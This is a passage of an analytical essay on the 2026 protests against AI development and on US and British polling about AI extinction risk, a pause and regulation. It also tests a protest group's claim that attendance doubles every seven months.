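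Some of the chants sounded like lines from a film. "We don't want a robot war" suggests a revolt of machines, or perhaps a war fought with them, more than the loss of control that Trazzi had in mind. One protester carried a placard, made with the help of AI, showing humanoid versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini dropping out of a race.

The group had announced rallies in about 20 cities, including Montreal and Berlin. Clémence Peyrot of Pause IA, PauseAI's French branch, led one in Paris, according to *Manifestations Stop The AI Race*, a summary on the French news aggregator Head Topics. The Greek site Zougla reproduces a social media post about a march in New York the same day.

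On 19 November, Anthropic's first day as a listed company, protesters demonstrated on both American coasts. The news site El Badil reported in Arabic that about 30 people gathered outside the Nasdaq stock exchange in New York and that police arrested several of them. Their banners called for a freeze on AI, but also for an end to wars and to the American immigration enforcement agency.

The demonstrators outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco objected more specifically to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve AI systems with little or no human help. Sydney Von Arx of the group Ban RSI called for a worldwide ban on it. One sign said RSI stood for "Really stupid idea", according to Africanews' *Protesters demand human control over AI after Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

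A ban on RSI would be narrower than a pause, because people could still train better models if they did the research themselves. It would target the step that could set off an intelligence explosion. The ban would be hard to define, since engineers already use AI to write programs and a law would have to specify how much of the work a person must do. One of the chants, "ASI is not a race, build it at a human pace", implied that somebody would eventually build artificial superintelligence.

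Two days later PauseAI UK led its march from the BBC to Downing Street. Extinction was much more prominent there than in the October reports. Yeni Şafak quoted three marchers, and all of them mentioned it. Josh, 24, feared an AI "smarter than all humans". Chris distinguished the danger of extinction from cyberattacks, which he also thought important.

Pull The Plug called its own march for 5 December, again starting at the BBC. Its sign-up form invited people to join climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student blocs. It had marched with PauseAI UK in February. The two groups may have marched separately, two weeks apart, only because their plans differed, but as a result neither could count the other's supporters in its turnout.

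### Whether attendance doubles every seven months

In spring 2026 PauseAI UK said that attendance at its protests had been doubling about every seven months, though it described the trend as very rough. If *N*₀ people attend one protest, the number attending another *t* months later should be

*N* = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/7)

About 300 people marched through King's Cross on 28 February. The march of 21 November came 8.7 months later, so the formula predicts 300 × 2^(8.7/7), or roughly 710 people.

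Anews and Yeni Şafak both reported "hundreds" of marchers in November but gave no exact count, so their reports are consistent with very different rates of growth in turnout.

| Marchers in November | Time for attendance to double since February |
|---|---|
| 300 | No growth |
| 400 | 21 months |
| 500 | 12 months |
| 700 | 7 months |
| 900 | 5½ months |

The starting figure is uncertain too. PauseAI UK said it and Pull the Plug had brought equal numbers of people in February. If so, about 150 of the marchers came from PauseAI UK, and it needed only about 360 in November to stay on its trend. A crowd of 400 would then be a success for PauseAI UK but slow growth for protest against AI in London. The claim may be true, but the November reports do not confirm it.

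The figures for San Francisco are better, and they do not show steady growth. The lowest estimate for the July march was just over 200 people. If attendance had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about 300 by mid-November.

| Date | Protest | Published count |
|---|---|---|
| 17 September | San Francisco, outside the Salesforce conference | About two dozen (Torrez) |
| 20 October | San Francisco, outside OpenAI | About two dozen (KQED) |
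| 14 November | San Francisco, outside OpenAI | About 150 (AFP); about 100 (Head Topics) |
| 19 November | New York, outside Nasdaq | About 30 (El Badil) |
| 19 November | San Francisco, outside Anthropic | About 90, from "three times" New York's number (El Badil) |
| 21 November | London, to Downing Street | "Hundreds" (Anews, Yeni Şafak) |

None of the San Francisco protests with a published count was as large as July's, even though far more people had by then heard the warning. The movement may have spread out geographically. Two dozen people at each of the 50 places in the October walkout would have made a total of 1,200, several times the size of any march that year. Weekday protests may also attract fewer people, which would explain the smaller turnouts in September and October, but the 14 November protest was on a Saturday.

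Signing up is also much easier than marching. "Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 people, and even a crowd of 900 in London would be less than 5% of that. Some who signed up probably live too far away to attend.

PauseAI UK explains its growth by saying that people need different amounts of evidence before they become worried, and that these amounts follow a bell curve. As AI improves, more people reach their threshold. This is plausible, but it does not predict a constant doubling time. If the evidence increases in equal steps of one standard deviation, the usual measure of a bell curve's spread, each step multiplies the number of worried people by less than the one before. Going from three to two standard deviations below the average threshold multiplies it by about 17, the next step by about seven and the one after that by about three. The doubling time would therefore lengthen unless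 the evidence arrived faster and faster.

Even if attendance kept doubling every seven months, it would grow too slowly to avert what PauseAI UK fears. The group has imagined a march of a million people forcing a prime minister to open negotiations. Starting from 300, attendance would have to double almost 12 times, which would take until the end of 2032, two years after Coxon's deadline. The group's plan therefore relies on a shocking event to bring people out much faster. The events of September 2026 partly tested that idea, and sign-ups rose far more than attendance.

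### Panic, publicity and China

Eastman, who wrote about the September protests for the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, called the alarm a "manufactured" panic. Her headline cites the T-shirts and marching robots as signs of this. The protesters did plan their events, and Irreplaceable supplied a slogan. But sincere protesters also plan events and print T-shirts, so good organisation does not show whether a movement is sincere or staged.

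Funding might be a better way to tell them apart. PauseAI UK's costs were about £100,000 a year, and in spring 2026 it was asking for donations because its funding was about to run out. That is hard to reconcile with a wealthy sponsor stirring up panic in Britain, though it isn't evidence about the finances of the American groups.

Other sceptics similarly argued that talk of extinction advertises how powerful the companies' products are. Miller said he understood why people might suspect "some bizarre marketing stunt". The timing gives some support to the suspicion, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when its staff began warning that its technology might kill everyone.

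Coxon does not fit this theory well. He left Anthropic after four months, and employees had to stay for six before they owned any of their shares, so he gave up a stake in a company that was about to float. He may have gained fame, but a higher price for Anthropic's shares would not have made him richer. Hubinger stayed and so might benefit from the company's success, but "we do not yet have a plan" does not read like advertising. Amodei's motives are harder to judge, because the head of a company can sincerely fear a race and also prefer rules that suit his firm.

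The hardest objection for the protesters is that China would continue if the United States slowed down, and they mostly accept it. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer who was at the rally on 14 November, told AFP that if only Anthropic slowed down, OpenAI would get ahead, and that if only the United States slowed down, China would. He concluded that only a treaty could save the world from annihilation. Coxon agreed that companies needed to coordinate, but warned that people were using excessive fear of China to justify going faster.

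MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, had proposed a draft agreement in May modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. That treaty's record is partly encouraging, because far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many people expected in the 1960s. But it allowed the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons to keep them. The United States and the Soviet Union went on adding to their combined stockpile until the mid-1980s, and China did not join until 1992. A treaty on superintelligence would have to stop the two countries in the lead, which is harder. If it came early enough, it might have the advantage that neither country would have to give up a weapon it already owned.

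### Warnings and a share sale

By late November, governments had mostly responded with promises and warnings. A United Nations scientific panel on AI said that existing safeguards could not keep up with what AI systems could do. Democrats were due to take control of the US Congress in January, and Africanews expected this to bring tougher scrutiny of Anthropic. Protesters outside Anthropic's offices were still asking for strict regulation, and those outside Downing Street were still asking for a pause.

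Mint reported that Anthropic said it was taking steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in ...". Its documents for investors acknowledged the extreme risks of AI, according to Head Topics. Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose what could go wrong, so such statements mainly reflect legal caution, though protesters treated this one as a confession.

Investors were not put off, and Anthropic's share sale raised about $81 billion, valuing the company at $2 trillion. El Badil calls it the largest stock market debut in history. OpenAI had reportedly postponed its own debut until 2027. Anthropic planned to spend the money developing more Claude models. It had said in June that it expected to pause if its leading rivals verifiably did the same. After the sale, it would have to explain a pause to public shareholders as well.

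## What the public believes about extinction and a pause

In April 2023, a month before PauseAI's first protests, the polling firm YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Three years later, after marches, blockades and hunger strikes, YouGov (2026) put the question to 1,099 Americans and the figures had barely changed, at 18% and 27%.

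In the meantime, the total fell from 43% in November 2023, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), to 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov reports that concern was rising again by the second half of 2025. The fall to 36% and the later rise to 45% are both larger than sampling error alone would usually produce.

Our World in Data notes that such long-run, comparable data on opinion about AI are rare, because most surveys capture a single moment. Two older surveys do show that the fear predates ChatGPT. Monmouth University asked Americans in 2015 and again in January 2023 whether they worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence. In 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked about the long-run effect of machines able to do nearly all work.

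After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, more pollsters asked about the subject. Public First ran a poll for Politico, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed two weeks later. An earlier YouGov poll had the highest figures, though WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported them only by party.

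| Pollster | Date | Americans polled | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth | 2015 | Adults | Worry that AI could threaten humanity's existence | 44% very or somewhat worried |
| Zhang and Dafoe | June 2018 | 2,000 adults | Long-run effect of machines that do nearly all work | 12% "extremely bad", possibly extinction |
| Monmouth | January 2023 | Adults | As in 2015 | 55% very or somewhat worried |
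| YouGov | April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Concern that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, in WIOD | August 2023 | Registered voters | Whether AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | Yes: 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
| YouGov | 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | As in April 2023 | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
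| YouGov, in MarketingProfs | 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | As in April 2023 | 36% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov | 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | As in April 2023 | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| Public First, in The Express Tribune | 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Size of the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
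| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

### "Could", "concerned" and "almost certain"

Much of the variation in these results comes from differences in the questions. In 2023 about three-quarters of voters in each party agreed that AI *could* someday threaten the human race, while fewer than half of adults were *concerned* that it *would* end humanity. People can think a threat is possible without being concerned about it. The same firm ran both polls within a few months, so a change in public opinion probably doesn't explain the gap.

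How concerned people are about extinction doesn't depend only on how likely they think it is. Someone who puts the chance at 1% may be very concerned because everyone would die. Someone else may think extinction is likely in 300 years and not worry about it.

The most widely quoted figure of September 2026 was 63%, the sum of three answers in a Public First poll. Common Dreams used it in a headline about Americans who "fear AI could end humanity". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covered the same poll.

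| Risk that AI destroys humanity | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% |
| Significant | 20% | 37% |
| Moderate | 26% | 63% |

The 63% is a fair count of people who think the risk is more than low. Without those who answered "moderate", it falls to 37%, which is closer to a count of people who think the risk is high. Neither figure gives a p(doom), because "moderate" doesn't correspond to an agreed probability. An AI researcher who gave the typical answer of 5% or 10% could reasonably have chosen "moderate" or "significant".

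"Terrified" is harder to justify. When YouGov's April poll let people pick any number of words for their feelings about AI, 54% chose "cautious" and 23% chose "scared". Some may have become more frightened by September, but a person who sees a moderate risk is not necessarily terrified of it.

Quinnipiac's 73% is 28 points higher than YouGov's April figure. The alarming news between the two polls may explain part of the gap, as may the wording, since a system that "could potentially threaten human survival" would not necessarily end the human race. The answer options also mattered, since 18% of YouGov's respondents said they were not sure, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no opinion. If YouGov's unsure respondents had divided in the same way as the rest, its total would have been about 54%, closing roughly a third of the gap.

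Many of these opinions are probably not very firm. In October 2025, 61% of Americans told YouGov it was likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", according to Android Central. Six months later, 54% told YouGov that AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so. Some people must have changed their minds quickly or agreed with whichever statement they were shown. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41% were concerned. Slightly more were concerned about AI in April 2026, even though AI is only one of the technologies that could do it.

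### Slowing, pausing and banning

Most Americans want AI companies to go more slowly, but far fewer want them to stop. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports this finding from a mid-September CBS News/YouGov poll, and the other polls support it when their questions are compared.

The figures for the Reuters/Ipsos poll below come from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Common Dreams reported the poll by Data for Progress, a progressive firm, on the bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar. Future of Life Institute (2025) commissioned its own poll and had an interest in the result because it organised the pause letter. The British figures come from Opinium, as reported in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*.

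| Poll | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, September to October 2025 | An immediate pause until developers prove safety | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | A bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | More than two-thirds in favour |
| Public First, September 2026 | AI is "good enough", so pause; or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
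| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Whether slowing down would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Four speeds of development | 30% stop until somebody can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |
| Opinium, Britain, September 2026 | Several policies for the most powerful systems | 37% pause until there are stronger safeguards, 18% stop altogether |

Quinnipiac's result is the most informative because respondents could choose between stopping and slowing down. Public First offered only a pause or continued development, so many people who wanted to slow down probably picked the pause. That would explain why support for stopping was 18 points higher in Public First's poll than in Quinnipiac's. Support was highest in the two polls that asked whether people supported a single proposal, perhaps because respondents had no alternative to weigh it against.

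In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% chose the first option, which is close to PauseAI's demand. No option in the American polls closely matches Stop AI's permanent ban. The nearest result is from Britain, where 18% wanted development of the most powerful systems to stop altogether, though pollsters did not ask them about destroying the chatbots they already use. "Slow down" could describe many policies, including some that would not satisfy PauseAI, such as requiring a month of tests before each release.

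Public support for safety rules is much broader. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. A September 2025 Gallup poll, cited in Public Citizen's (2026) collection of surveys, found 80% in favour of safety and security rules when asked about a similar trade-off. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, though nobody yet knows how to guarantee one.

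Competition with other countries reduces support for caution less than politicians might expect. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% prioritized safe development and 23% prioritized staying ahead. But respondents were choosing between two good things in the abstract, without having to say what they would do if China took the lead or whether they would accept a fall in the value of their pension.

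### Extinction among other worries

YouGov's April 2026 poll is the best guide to how the fear of extinction compares with other fears about AI, because YouGov asked about many of them in the same way.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned |
|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% |
| Loss of personal privacy | 54% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% |
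| Creation of harmful weapons | 44% |
| Reinforcement of social biases | 37% |
| The end of the human race | 18% |

YouGov asked about 15 possible results of AI, some of which the table omits, and then asked about extinction separately. Fewer people were very concerned about extinction than about any of the 15. The concern about human oversight is more encouraging for the protesters, because loss of control is a step in the extinction argument. Many people who doubt that AI will cause extinction already dislike the idea of machines making decisions that nobody checks.

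In 2023, at least four other possible causes of human extinction each concerned more Americans than AI did. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% named humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% named AI agents acting on their own. A pause might appeal to both groups, since it would also keep criminals and armies from getting more capable tools. But the first group could equally well want tougher policing of existing tools.

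People's everyday worry about AI is about work. TechSpot's *Pew survey* reports that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, about 8 in 10 adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes one respondent, Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch, whose main fear was a line of self-driving trucks running day and night on his motorway. He then brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said he had no way to control what happened.

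### The November 2026 midterms

After the midterm elections on 3 November 2026, Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked voters what had driven their votes. AI came last, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

Other exit polls seem to contradict this, but they asked different questions. Cygnal measured which issue came first for voters. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, cite an NBC News poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Voters can call several issues major, though, and Nazzaro and Frazin report that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy worried them most. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports large majorities against building a data centre nearby. Both polls asked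 about data centres, which people can oppose without having any view on superintelligence.

Most people who oppose data centres seem to do so for reasons other than extinction. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities. When asked to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Another 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and its makers. One of them wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is close to what PauseAI wants, but extinction was not among the main reasons people gave.

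The side opposing data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, adds that political groups campaigning for faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. One network of such groups had started with about $100 million. Politicians may conclude that it is safe to oppose AI companies, even if few voters would punish them for ignoring extinction. That would help the protesters, who need allies in government more than they need the public to rank extinction first. But Congress could also restrict data centres because of water and electricity bills, then decide that it needs to do nothing more about AI.

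### Party and country

In August 2023, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to think AI could threaten the human race. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by September 2026 concern had risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%.

Part of this shift probably came before the September warnings. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans between late 2024 and August 2026. Trump returned to office during that period and promoted AI as a national priority. Many people may have based their view of AI on their view of him, though the surveys do not test this.

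Trump and Harris voters gave fairly similar answers when Public First asked whether AI would destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) shows that 17% of each group thought it almost certainly would, and that 26% of Harris voters called the risk significant, compared with 17% of Trump voters. Harris voters favoured a pause over continued development by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters split 44% to 40%.

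Democrats and Republicans agree more about regulation. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict rules for AI. This agreement may help the protesters more than high support in one party if a pause becomes a Democratic cause, since a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

Opinion in other rich democracies looks similar. Public First asked the same questions of more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. According to the Ukrainian news site Irtafax, between 45% and 51% of people in each of these countries and the United States favoured a pause, while between 31% and 40% wanted development to continue. Between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk. Americans were more likely than the rest to think AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The average across the six countries was 12%, which implies about 11%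 in the other five. Public First did not poll in China, whose government would have to join any treaty that the protesters would consider adequate.

### Whether protest or news changed minds

There is little evidence in the polls' timing that protest raised public concern. Monmouth's figure rose by 11 points before PauseAI existed. YouGov's fell between 2023 and late 2024, while PauseAI spread from one country to thirteen. Gallup found a similar pattern in general attitudes to AI, which improved for two years and then became less favorable in 2026, especially among young adults. Fear of extinction seems to rise and fall with people's general attitude to AI, which depends on their jobs, their children's schools and the products they use.

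Americans were already growing more negative about AI before September 2026. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier. In May, 71% said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The marches in this period drew hundreds of people in two cities, and most Americans probably never heard of them.

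News reached far more people. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed reports that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Yet September's news had little effect on general attitudes. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, a change small enough to be chance. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% saw more harm than good in AI, slightly fewer than in March. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, fewer than in a different pollster's May survey.

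The September news may have affected beliefs about extinction more than beliefs about AI in daily life. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found that worry grew in Britain after the warnings. In Opinium's poll, almost one in four Britons said the warnings had led them to use AI less or stop. People often misjudge why they changed a habit, and some of these respondents may have been losing interest in AI anyway.

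Experiments are better at isolating a cause. The headline experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi show that news about catastrophe can change people's answers, at least briefly. The experiments on militant and moderate groups were not about AI, so they cannot show whether protest against AI also changes people's answers.

Pollsters could test a march directly by asking the same question in two similar cities, A and B, before and after a march in A. The effect of the march would be

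(A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

If concern rose from 50% to 56% in A and from 50% to 54% in B, the march would account for 2 points of the rise in A and national news for the other 4. Measuring so small an effect is expensive because it requires large polls. With 1,000 people in each of the four polls, the margin of error on the 2-point estimate would be about 6 points. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take about 9,600 people per poll. Pollsters could use fewer people if they interviewed the same ones twice, because comparing each person's answers would remove much of the random variation.

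An experiment could separate the effects of marches and resignations more cheaply. Researchers would randomly show people a report of a march, a report of an AI researcher's resignation, both or neither, and ask them about extinction and a pause immediately and a month later. They would also need to know how many people normally see such reports. If a report of a march raised concern by 5 points among those who saw it, but only 4% of adults did, concern among all adults would rise by 0.2 points.

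Even this would miss an indirect effect that PauseAI hopes for. Protest might persuade a few employees, journalists or politicians to speak out, and their warnings might then reach everyone else. In a poll, the change in opinion would appear to come from the news. To estimate how much the protesters contributed, researchers would have to ask the people who spoke out what had persuaded them, preferably before those people learned which answer the movement preferred.
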